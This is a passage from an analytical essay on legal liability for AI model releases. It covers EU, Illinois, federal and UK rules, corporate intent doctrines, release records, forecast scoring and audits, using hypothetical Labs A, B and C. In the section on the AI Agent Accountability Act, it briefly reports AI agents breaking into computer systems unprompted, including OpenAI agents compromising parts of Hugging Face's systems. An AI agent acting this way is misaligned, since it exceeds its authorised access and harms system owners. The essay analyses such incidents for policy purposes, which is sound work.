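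How regulators interpret "reasonable" also matters for free expression. A cautious provider could block every nude image, including sex education and art, because it risks a large fine if it allows too much and faces no penalty for overblocking. The Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, predate the ban but take a moderate position on general-purpose systems. Under the guidelines, providers should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. That makes the second limb similar to the ordinary negligence test, except that a public regulator enforces it before anyone has been hurt.

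### Recklessness and reason to know

A developer's liability can depend on whether the law requires recklessness or only carelessness. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have protected some developers from liability for careless releases. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make some developers criminally liable for carelessness.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or at a computing cost above $100m. Under the bill, a developer is not liable for a "critical harm" that it did not intentionally or recklessly cause if it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report of its risk assessments at the time of release.

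A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either by contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

Because the protection covers only critical harms, it creates an odd threshold. A careless developer whose model shuts down a power grid by itself, causing $900m in property damage, could be sued for negligence. If the damage reached $1bn, the same developer would be protected, and the victims would have to prove more than negligence.

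Supporters can defend this protection by arguing that claims from a single disaster could bankrupt a developer that had behaved much as its competitors did, and that fear of this might keep useful models off the market. In return, the public would get documents that a developer might not otherwise publish. Opponents can reply that the threat of large claims makes companies spend money on preventing large disasters, and that the documents give the public little in return. The developer writes the protocol itself and chooses its own danger thresholds. It has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so under the bill's wording it could abandon the monitoring it described a week after release and keep its protection.

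The bill also affects how much a developer wants to learn. Recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, so a forecast like Lab A's could become the claimant's best evidence. Lab C has no such forecast. If its published protocol promised a misuse test, Lab C would lose the protection by cancelling the test, whatever its managers thought. But the bill does not prescribe a particular test, so Lab C could have written a protocol that never mentioned one. It could even have skipped both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between its model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

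SB 3444 stalled in the Illinois Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after four extensions of committee deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to five in the Senate and 110 to none in the House. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, SB 315 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $3m per violation, and creates no right for private citizens to sue. Unlike SB 3444, it does not offer developers immunity in exchange for publication.

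The federal bill responds to incidents in which AI agents broke into computers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI has acknowledged, for example, that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The law does not recognise an agent as having intent, and the company may not have intended the access.

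Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for the two groups it covers:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable, in both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

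The rule for operators is hard to interpret because it attributes recklessness, a state of mind, to the agent. A court might ask whether a person who behaved as the agent did would have been reckless, or whether the operator was. The rule for developers avoids this problem because it depends on what the company knew or should have known.

Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule for developers. In a newspaper article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* summarises, he said prosecutors could charge companies that "know" their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The broader "reason to know" standard makes a large difference to Lab C. A company that never tests its agent may not know what the agent can do, but published reports of similar agents breaking into networks give the company reason to know. So cancelling the test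 would save Lab C $50,000 but give it no legal advantage.

Hawley defends the bill by arguing that AI agents are products, and that companies would train them more carefully if they had to pay for the damage. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm supported the general aim but urged Congress to take the simpler route of making developers strictly liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human criminals, could limit hacking laws. He also thought existing state law on civil wrongs was flexible enough to deal with many cases.

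Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Joni Ernst acknowledged fears about the technology but said the country had to keep innovating. President Trump has repeatedly opposed new rules and said in September that existing powers were sufficient, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The same article describes a separate Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

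Another objection to the bill is legal, because criminal law usually reserves prison for people who at least noticed a risk, and "reason to know" would reach people who did not. The first part of the developer rule would exclude hardly anyone, because a developer of any good coding agent has reason to know that it can find and exploit software flaws. Liability would then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a manager deciding whether to release a model would have to guess how a jury might judge them years later. Juries routinely decide such questions in civil cases, where the losing side does not face prison.

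The bill raises the same difficulty for open weights as the EU ban does. It also might not cover some open releases, because a lab that publishes only a model could say that the developer of the agent is whoever connects the model to tools and lets it act. MeriTalk's summary does not settle either point.

Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The next Congress could be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that a group of business leaders has called for AI liability rules. But Trump could still veto a bill.

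### The rules applied to Labs A, B and C

The table below assumes that each lab is subject to every rule, and that Lab B gives technical support to customers it knows to be intruders. An asterisk marks a rule that does not cover these computer intrusions. In those rows, an intrusion stands in for the infringement, image or other harm that the rule does cover. SB 3444 covers some cyberattacks but not these intrusions, for the same reasons that California's SB 53 does not cover them. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* have asterisks because each interpreted a statute on another subject, although courts may apply their reasoning about aiding and abetting more widely.

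| Rule | Lab A: forecast six intrusions | Lab B: needs intruders' money | Lab C: cancelled its misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cox*: inducement or a tailored service* | Not liable, since knowledge is not enough | Probably liable if the support encouraged break-ins | Not liable, even if wilfully blind |
| *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*: conscious help with a wrong* | Probably not liable, since it treats all users alike | Probably liable for break-ins that its support helped | Probably not liable, for the same reason as Lab A |
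| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A: intended misuse, or belief that it is likely | Guilty on a literal reading, but prosecution unlikely | Strong case, since it knowingly supplies intruders | Guilty only if its managers believed misuse likely |
| Crime and Policing Act, section 72: made or adapted for abuse* | Not guilty | Guilty if it adapted the model for intruders | Not guilty |
| Crime and Policing Act, section 99: a reasonable person's view of what the product is for* | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty, since it passed over reasonable precautions | Probably not guilty |
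| EU ban: purpose or missing safeguards* | Depends on its safeguards | Depends on its safeguards, and on whether serving intruders counts as its purpose | Depends on its safeguards, which it cannot show that it tested |
| SB 3444 (stalled): no protection if intentional or reckless* | Loses protection if the risk was unjustified | Loses protection | May keep protection, unless its own protocol promised the test |
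| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed): reason to know and no reasonable safeguards | If the model counts as an agent, depends on its safeguards | Same as Lab A, with worse evidence about its motives | Same as Lab A, since public reports gave it reason to know |

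## Whose intention and knowledge count in a company

The verdicts on Labs A, B and C treat each lab as if it had one mind. In a real company, the facts that would show knowledge or intention may be spread among employees who never compare them.

Suppose three people at Lab B each have different information relevant to its $8m sales forecast. A tester has found that a third of the requests in a trial of the model came from users trying to break into other people's computers, but she can't see who they are. A sales manager knows that $5m of the forecast will come from anonymous customers who pay in cryptocurrency, but he can't see what they ask the model to do. The executive who approves the release has seen only the $8m total and a note that testing is complete. Someone with all of this information would strongly suspect that the lab depends on intruders for its profit, but nobody at the lab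 has all of it.

### A senior manager's state of mind

English criminal courts traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior to be part of that directing mind, so Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price that he should have corrected.

Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the company's activities. A similar rule previously covered only economic crimes, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing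 Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all* (2026) adds that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, so a lab's head of safety could count without being a director.

The rule applies only if one senior manager commits the whole offence. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to supply a program believing that intruders are likely to use it. Lab B's executive supplies the model but doesn't believe this. The tester may believe it, but she is too junior. The sales manager may be senior enough, but he doesn't know what his customers are doing. Lab B therefore probably commits no offence.

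This gives an executive who fears prosecution a reason not to ask for test results. Clyde & Co expect the opposite effect, because companies will be under more pressure to make senior managers oversee compliance. Even a manager who wants to know may not find out. In the ThyssenKrupp case, staff cleaned up the plant before the chief executive's visits.

The rule can also be too harsh. If Lab A's head of sales used his position to help a gang, Lab A could be guilty even if it had forbidden this and trained him properly, because section 250 has no defence for companies with good compliance procedures. Foreign developers get limited protection, because a company isn't liable under the section if all the conduct took place outside the UK, unless the company would have been guilty had it done the same thing there itself.

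### The sum of what employees know

An American court dealt with scattered knowledge by adding it up. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on each of 31 occasions by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*

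The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew about a withdrawal and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape liability by doing so. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* says the ruling lets prosecutors prove a wilful violation through either collective knowledge or flagrant indifference to legal duties.

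Under this rule, Lab B knows how often people misused its model in the trial and that anonymous customers will provide $5m. It's less clear whether Lab B knows that the anonymous customers are the intruders. Those customers might be security researchers who value privacy, while the intruders use stolen accounts in other people's names. The bank's case required no such inference, because anyone who knew both the size of a withdrawal and the reporting rule would know that the bank had to file a report.

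Adding up what employees knew also gives a warning that managers discussed for a week the same weight as one that an engineer filed among a thousand false alarms, and it does not show what the company was trying to do. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine what innocent employees knew to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims. Indifference is a better guide to fault here. An assessor could find out whether Lab B had ever compared its test results with its sales records, and how much time and money that would have taken.

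### A culture that tolerates crime

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault without finding a guilty manager. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the law attributes that state of mind to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove the authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies and practices throughout the company or in the part where the offence took place.

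Suppose Lab B's written policy forbids sales to intruders, but the last tester who reported a suspicious customer lost her bonus, and her colleagues now don't report such customers. A court could treat the lab as having permitted the resulting offences even though the executive knew nothing about them.

A bad culture can have many causes. A lab that never got round to training its staff has failed to maintain a culture of compliance, but it is odd to say that it therefore intended their crimes. Culture may also vary between teams, so a jury has to decide which team's attitudes represent the company. Prosecutors have seldom used these provisions.

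### Intention shown by a company's systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues instead, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), that companies reveal their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually use, which may differ from those in their manuals. Because systems exist to coordinate people's behaviour, a company that runs one is acting deliberately. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on how the system works.

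Bant compares this to a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The first time may be a mistake, but if the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the method, we can sensibly conclude that the cook means to make them. Bant would similarly require a company to explain why a result its system repeatedly produced was a mistake.

The High Court of Australia considered this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses funded by government loans. It paid recruiters 20% of the fees for each student still enrolled on the date the student became liable for the debt. The college had recorded more than 200 complaints about recruiters in two years. As safeguards, staff contacted new students to check that they understood the cost, and the college withdrew students who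 never went online and could not be reached.

In September 2015, the college dropped both safeguards to increase its profits. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* reports that enrolments increased about twentyfold over the next year, while the share of students who did not complete their course rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. The college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9m, according to Shepparton News.

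The college argued that it had not acted unconscionably, because it had not intended to enrol people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt. All seven judges ruled against it, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, with two others agreeing, held that the argument was wrong in principle because a court could take account of reasonably foreseeable consequences. Justices Gordon and Edelman held that the college did intend these enrolments. Justice Edelman accepted that the college might not have wanted the enrolments for their own sake, but found that it had chosen them as a means to profit.

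Lawyers disagree about how much support the systems approach received. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published within about a week of the judgment, presents it as the whole court's finding. Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, whereas Ashurst lists Beech-Jones as agreeing with Gageler and Jagot on the intention argument. Bant describes the court's endorsement as partial. The case also concerned a civil consumer law, so it doesn't establish that a criminal court would find intention in the same way.

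Edelman described systems that a company builds with the authority of senior people, while Gordon also included practices that develop without a formal decision. If Lab B's sales staff gradually stopped checking customers' identities, Edelman's version might not apply until somebody senior approved the change. Bant prefers Gordon's broader version because the narrower one would again let a company rely on its executives' ignorance.

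The broader version can mistake a predictable side effect for a purpose. A hospital's night shifts lead to some errors every year, but the hospital does not run them to harm patients. An assessor should therefore check whether the company gains from the harm and protects the practices that cause it. The hospital gains nothing from errors and would welcome a cheap way to prevent them. The college abandoned a way to prevent bad enrolments because it was losing fees.

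### Intentions that no member has

The systems approach seems to imply that a company can intend something none of its members intends. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them.

Their argument relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers have to decide whether Lab B should sell to anonymous customers. They agree to sell only if the lab needs the money, the law allows it and the risk to others is acceptable, and they vote on each condition separately.

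| | Lab needs the money | Law allows it | Risk is acceptable | Should the lab sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Manager 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Manager 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every manager opposes the sale, but each condition passes by two votes to one. The lab sells if it follows its procedure, but if it follows the managers' unanimous conclusion, it contradicts its own view that all the conditions are met. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a group cannot always avoid such contradictions if it gives every member equal weight and decides each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most or all of its members reject.

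Sceptics reply that only people have intentions. The Australian legal magazine LSJ describes the traditional legal position as being that a corporation can think and act only through human beings. In "Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility" (2003), the philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues that a company's "intention" is only a metaphor, and that blaming the company can let the people who acted escape blame. On this view, the three managers chose to be bound by the votes, somebody then set up the sales, and all of them intended to carry out the decision even if they disliked it.

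The sceptics are right about this example, since people knew what the lab had decided and carried it out. The example shows that a company's decision can differ from what its members think best, but not that a company can have an intention nobody shares. A regulator who accepts the sceptics' view can still use Bant's evidence, because a company's systems help to predict what it will do after its present managers leave.

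List and Pettit's account also gives less support to collective knowledge than it appears to. A group can believe something only if it has a process that turns its members' information into a view that can guide its actions. Lab B had no process for combining the tester's findings with the sales manager's. On this account, the lab did not believe that its profit came from intruders, but it was at fault for organising itself in a way that kept it from finding out.

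### Reading Lab B's systems

Bant's approach is most useful when a lab's records contain no incriminating memo. In an earlier Australian case, a college called Empower had issued no scripts telling recruiters to mislead people, and the regulator did not allege that any officer knew of a particular abuse. The judge still found that its recruitment system showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection, because it paid untrained recruiters by commission and targeted groups that included disadvantaged communities. For Lab B, an assessor could examine three parts of the business:

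- **Pricing.** Suppose verified customers pay $500 a month and customers who refuse an identity check pay $2,000. The higher price suggests that the lab knows some buyers value anonymity highly. A lab worried about misuse would be more likely to restrict what anonymous accounts can do.
- **Sales targets.** Another Australian college dropped recruiters who brought in too few students, but took much less care over their training and conduct. If Lab B dismisses resellers who miss a quota for anonymous accounts and never checks who their customers are, its targets show which results it cares about.
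- **Complaint handling.** Suppose engineers answer 90% of complaints about blocked exploits within two days, while nobody reads the mailbox for victims' reports. The lab has shown that it can respond quickly, so a shortage of staff would not fully explain why it ignores the victims.

Each practice could have an innocent explanation. Anonymous accounts might cost more because payment fraud is common among them. Lab B would find it harder to explain all three together, especially if it had once required identity checks and dropped them after half its customers left. That would closely resemble the college's decision to remove its safeguards.

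This evidence would show that Lab B aims to attract and keep intruders as customers, but not that it intends their break-ins. Edelman could treat bad enrolments as the college's means to profit because the college earned a fee for each one that lasted until the set date. Lab B's intruders, however, might pay whether or not their break-ins succeed.

A company's systems provide less evidence about a single decision than about a pattern of decisions. Lab C cancelled one test before one release, which could be a mistake. If it cancelled the misuse test before four releases in a row but kept every test of how well the model served paying customers, the pattern would be much harder to excuse.

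### Who approves a release

Developers' published frameworks identify some of the people whose knowledge would matter. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group must review detailed reports on the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk of severe harm, and then make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and could base it on that recommendation rather than the reports. The board can reverse the decision.

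The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who received internal feedback and a report on the model's capabilities. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share both with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors. Anthropic has since replaced that version. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to judge the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. It named several internal councils that might review the company's plans, but no individual who had to read the evidence.

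These procedures would help Lab B's tester more than its sales manager, because they give test results a route to senior people but none expressly requires anyone to report how much of the expected income comes from customers who may be intruders. They also concentrate on extreme harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so six ordinary intrusions a year would fall far below it. An executive at Lab B could follow a framework like these in full and still approve the release without learning how much of the income was expected to come from possible intruders.

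## Recording and auditing a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer can bring together what its testers, sales staff and executives know in a release record, a dated file of the developer's purposes, forecasts, tests, alternatives and reasons. An assessor cannot tell directly from the record what anyone was thinking, but can later compare its claims with payment records, messages and test results.

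### What to write down before a release

The six entries below combine the philosophical and legal tests for intent and foreseeability. No law or company prescribes them in this form. An entry is useful only if other evidence could show it is false, so the last column lists where an assessor might find such evidence.

| Entry | Question | Evidence that could contradict the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users and sources of income | Would the release be worthwhile without misusers? | Payment records, advertising, sales targets |
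| Forecast harms, with probabilities | What did the developer expect to happen? | Earlier drafts, staff messages, test results that point to other figures |
| Alternatives rejected, with reasons | What would it have cost to prevent some of the harm? | Suppliers' quotes, earlier spending that implies different priorities |
| Safeguards tested | Did the developer have a serious reason to trust that misuse would fail? | Outsiders who get past the safeguards, signs that staff tested a different version |
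| Findings that would stop the release | Would worse news have changed the decision? | A limit that moved after the results came in, no preparations for stopping |
| Who was told what, and when | Whose knowledge can count as the developer's? | Access logs, meeting notes, interviews with staff |

A developer should break down its expected income by how well it knows the customers, and say whether it would still make a profit without the group it knows least about. A statement like "we serve the security community" gives an assessor almost no information. A forecast of misuse should include a number, a time period and a description of the harm, because "some misuse is possible" is true of every capable model.

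Distorted records are a separate problem. If all three labs were honest, their records might read like this:

| Entry | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and income | $10m from lawful users | $3m from lawful users, $5m from anonymous customers who are probably intruders | $10m from lawful users |
| Forecast | Six added intrusions a year if published, one if hosted | Six if published | None |
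| Alternatives | Hosting, rejected because it would earn $1m less | Identity checks, rejected because anonymous customers would leave | Hosting, rejected for the same reason as at Lab A; a $50,000 misuse test, cancelled |
| Safeguards | Refusals, which users can remove by retraining | Refusals; in a trial, a third of requests came from intruders | Not tested |
| Stopping point | More than ten added intrusions a year | None | None |
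| Who knew | The managers who approved the release saw the forecast | The tester knew about the requests, the sales manager about the income | The manager who cancelled the test, and anyone who had warned that manager about the result |

Lab B's record puts the tester's finding next to the sales manager's, so the executive who signs it can no longer rely on the $8m total. Lab C's record is mostly blank, but someone has to explain why. If a manager writes that the lab could not afford the $50,000 misuse test, an assessor can check that claim against the lab's other spending that month.

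An auditor can learn more about Lab A's priorities from its stopping point than from its forecast. Suppose that hosting always adds a sixth as many intrusions as publishing. At Lab A's stopping point of ten added intrusions a year, hosting would prevent about 8.3 of them and cost the lab $1m in income. A lab that switches to hosting there values preventing each intrusion at about $120,000. A lab that counted the victims' average loss of $600,000 in full would switch at two added intrusions a year. The stopping point gives an estimate of how much Lab A values preventing an intrusion before anyone has been hurt, whereas its decision to publish showed only that the value was below $200,000.

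### Scoring the forecasts

Assessors can score a forecast if it states a probability for something they can later check. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts that is now the usual measure. In its common form for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

(f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. If it does not occur, they score 0.09 and 0.81.

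Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an attack has a probability of 0.3 can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 if she says so. If she says 0.1 to reassure her managers, she can expect 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. The same holds for any belief p, because the expected score for a forecast f, p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², is smallest when f equals p. This only helps if the forecaster cares about the score, and a lab might accept a bad one in exchange for an early release.

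One release is not enough to judge whether a forecaster is reliable. If an attack occurs, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 scores much better than one who said 0.3, even though 0.3 may have been the true probability. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a serious attack within a year at 10%, and an assessor thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. After a year without an attack, the probability that the lab was right rises only from 50% to 53%, because that outcome was likely either way. If the lab had instead made 50 separate forecasts of 10% and five of the events had occurred, the probability that its forecasts were right would be about 86%.

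No developer makes 50 major releases, but a developer can make many smaller forecasts about each one: whether outside testers will bypass the safeguards within two weeks, whether more than 1% of accounts will trigger the misuse classifier, or whether a rival will publish comparable weights within six months. The last forecast helps check claims about marginal risk. These outcomes are not fully independent, since one weakness in a safeguard can make several forecasts wrong at once. A developer that predicts its test results well may also still be bad at predicting disasters.

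The Brier score is also poor at detecting carelessness about rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, a lab that always says 1% will average 0.0099 in the long run, and a lab that always says zero will average 0.01. An assessor can instead use a logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to an event that then occurred.

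Lab A's main forecast is difficult to score by any method, because nobody can observe the same year without the release. The lab can add a forecast about something observable, such as how many intrusions investigators will trace to its model. If it expects an average of six a year and they happen independently, there is a 6% chance of two or fewer and an 8% chance of ten or more. Fifteen intrusions in a year would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. But some of the traced intrusions might have happened without the release.

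### Whether assessors would agree

Even when everyone accepts a record as accurate, assessors still have to judge the developer's state of mind from it. If competent assessors chose different grades of fault from the same facts, a developer could not predict how they would judge its release.

In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested how well ordinary people apply the Model Penal Code's four grades of mental state. They wrote 30 short stories in which a man called John causes harm, for example by leaving planks on a trail where cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions that differed only in a sentence about John's state of mind, which made him purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless. In the reckless version of the planks story, he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but he wants to get on with his carpentry.

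In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read one version of every story and chose which of the five states' definitions fitted it best. Nine professors of criminal law had already sorted all 150 versions and agreed with the intended answer 84% of the time. The public did much worse with the three middle states. Ginther, Shen and colleagues then repeated the task with 96 new people and simpler definitions (*The Language of Mens Rea*, 2014).

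| John's state of mind | Correct answers, Shen and colleagues | Correct answers, Ginther and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% |

People were not guessing at random, which would have produced 20% in every row. But in the first experiment, when John was reckless, they called him "knowing" 42% of the time, slightly more often than they called him "reckless". At those rates, two people judging the same reckless story would choose the same label only about 35% of the time, or somewhat more if some stories were clearer than others. If "knowing" and "reckless" counted as one category, they would agree about 69% of the time.

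The wording caused part of the trouble. The original definition of recklessness mentioned consciously disregarding a risk, and some people may have inferred that a man who acts knowingly does not do that. Ginther and colleagues removed the phrase. In a later experiment, with 186 people and nine of the stories, they also changed how the stories described John's recklessness. Earlier, 42% of people had correctly called him reckless when he realised that harm was "very likely" but went ahead, whereas 70% did when he realised only that there was "some risk". Across the five new descriptions, between 52% and 70% of answers were correct, compared with 39% to 54% for the old ones.

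Knowledge and recklessness are easiest to confuse when a person thinks harm is likely but not certain, as will be the case in many releases. If the minutes record only that managers thought misuse "very likely", one assessor may call them knowing and another reckless. A numerical forecast removes this source of disagreement if the assessors have agreed beforehand what probability counts as practical certainty. If they set the threshold at 95%, for example, a forecast of 60% does not count as knowledge.

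A probability does not help assessors decide whether the risk was justified. The experiments offer little reassurance about this, because Ginther and colleagues dropped the word "unjustified" from their definitions and wrote the stories so that John never had a good enough reason for what he did. A lab, however, usually has some good reason to release its model. The dispute over Lab A is mostly about whether an extra $1m and the benefits to lawful users justify five more intrusions, and two assessors could disagree about that even if they agreed on every probability.

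People also did not punish knowledge and recklessness differently. In the first study, 196 participants without definitions rated how much John deserved to be punished, on a scale from 0 to 9. Shen and colleagues found a significant difference between the knowing and reckless versions in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six, participants punished recklessness more. With the simpler definitions, average ratings were 5.7 for purposeful John, 4.9 for knowing, 4.8 for reckless, 3.4 for negligent and 1.4 for blameless. Better wording helped people tell knowledge from recklessness but did not widen the gap between their punishments for the two, so many of them apparently saw the distinction and did not think it mattered much.

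Later work fits this interpretation. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) is more optimistic that people can apply the Code's grades with little or no training, but finds that they consider recklessness enough for punishment in cases where the law tends to require knowledge. According to *Belief States in Criminal Law*, jurors attribute knowledge to defendants too readily, and are influenced by features of a case that should not affect what "knowledge" means. People may also attribute intention too readily. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment about an employer whose worker was electrocuted. Even when the employer had put the risk at 3%, 35% of people who read a version in which he acted recklessly said he had injured the worker intentionally.

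These findings come from online volunteers who spent about a minute on each story, whereas an auditor would have weeks and a jury would deliberate. The professors' results suggest that training helps considerably. But the stories told readers what John was thinking, and an assessor of a real release won't have that information. It would therefore be sensible for an assessor to report the evidence first (the forecast, the rejected options and the income that depended on misusers) and to treat the grade as a separate judgment that someone else might make differently.

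### What auditors may see and must judge

Outsiders can check a release record only if they can see the evidence behind it. Lawmakers and companies have proposed several kinds of audit, which differ in what the auditor would see and what question they would have to answer.

The outside auditors that Illinois's SB 315 requires can compare a company's published safety framework with its conduct, for instance by requesting the results of every test the framework mentions. This would expose Lab C if it had promised a misuse test. It would be less useful against Lab B, whose problem is in its sales figures, because an auditor would have no reason to look at those figures if the framework did not mention customers.

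The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for judging whether a developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level, so auditors' access and standards could have varied. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

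AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct to that agency. Such rules can make an audit more trustworthy, but they do not determine what the auditor examines.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a release record. The code is voluntary, but signatories whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of those models. They must explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that would no longer be true, and how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside advice influenced them. With some exceptions, they must also let independent evaluators test the model. A regulator with such a report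 would have much of the information in the entries on forecasts, safeguards and stopping points, but would not necessarily learn which customers the developer was counting on.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator on site can notice things that never reach a written report, such as a cancelled test or an argument about where to set a limit, so this arrangement could be the best of the five for finding out who knew what. But the pledges are voluntary, so each company can decide which meetings evaluators attend and which files they open. It may see no reason to show its sales records to a safety specialist.

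None of the five requires the auditor to decide whether a developer intended harm. This is probably right, because people have so much trouble with the grades of fault and an accusation of intent is so serious. An auditor can confirm that $5m of expected income came from customers who refused identity checks, or that a manager received a warning on a particular day, without judging anybody's state of mind. A court can decide later whether there was intent, if it needs to. More importantly, safety audits tend to leave out the commercial evidence that a finding of intent would depend on. A rule requiring developers to show auditors their expected income by type of customer would partly fix this.

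### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, shows how much of a release record an outsider can piece together from what a developer publishes. Before the release, OpenAI issued two statements about the model's cyber abilities. On release day, it published a safety summary and a long technical report called a system card.

The evidence of foresight is strong. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it meets either of two conditions:

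- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

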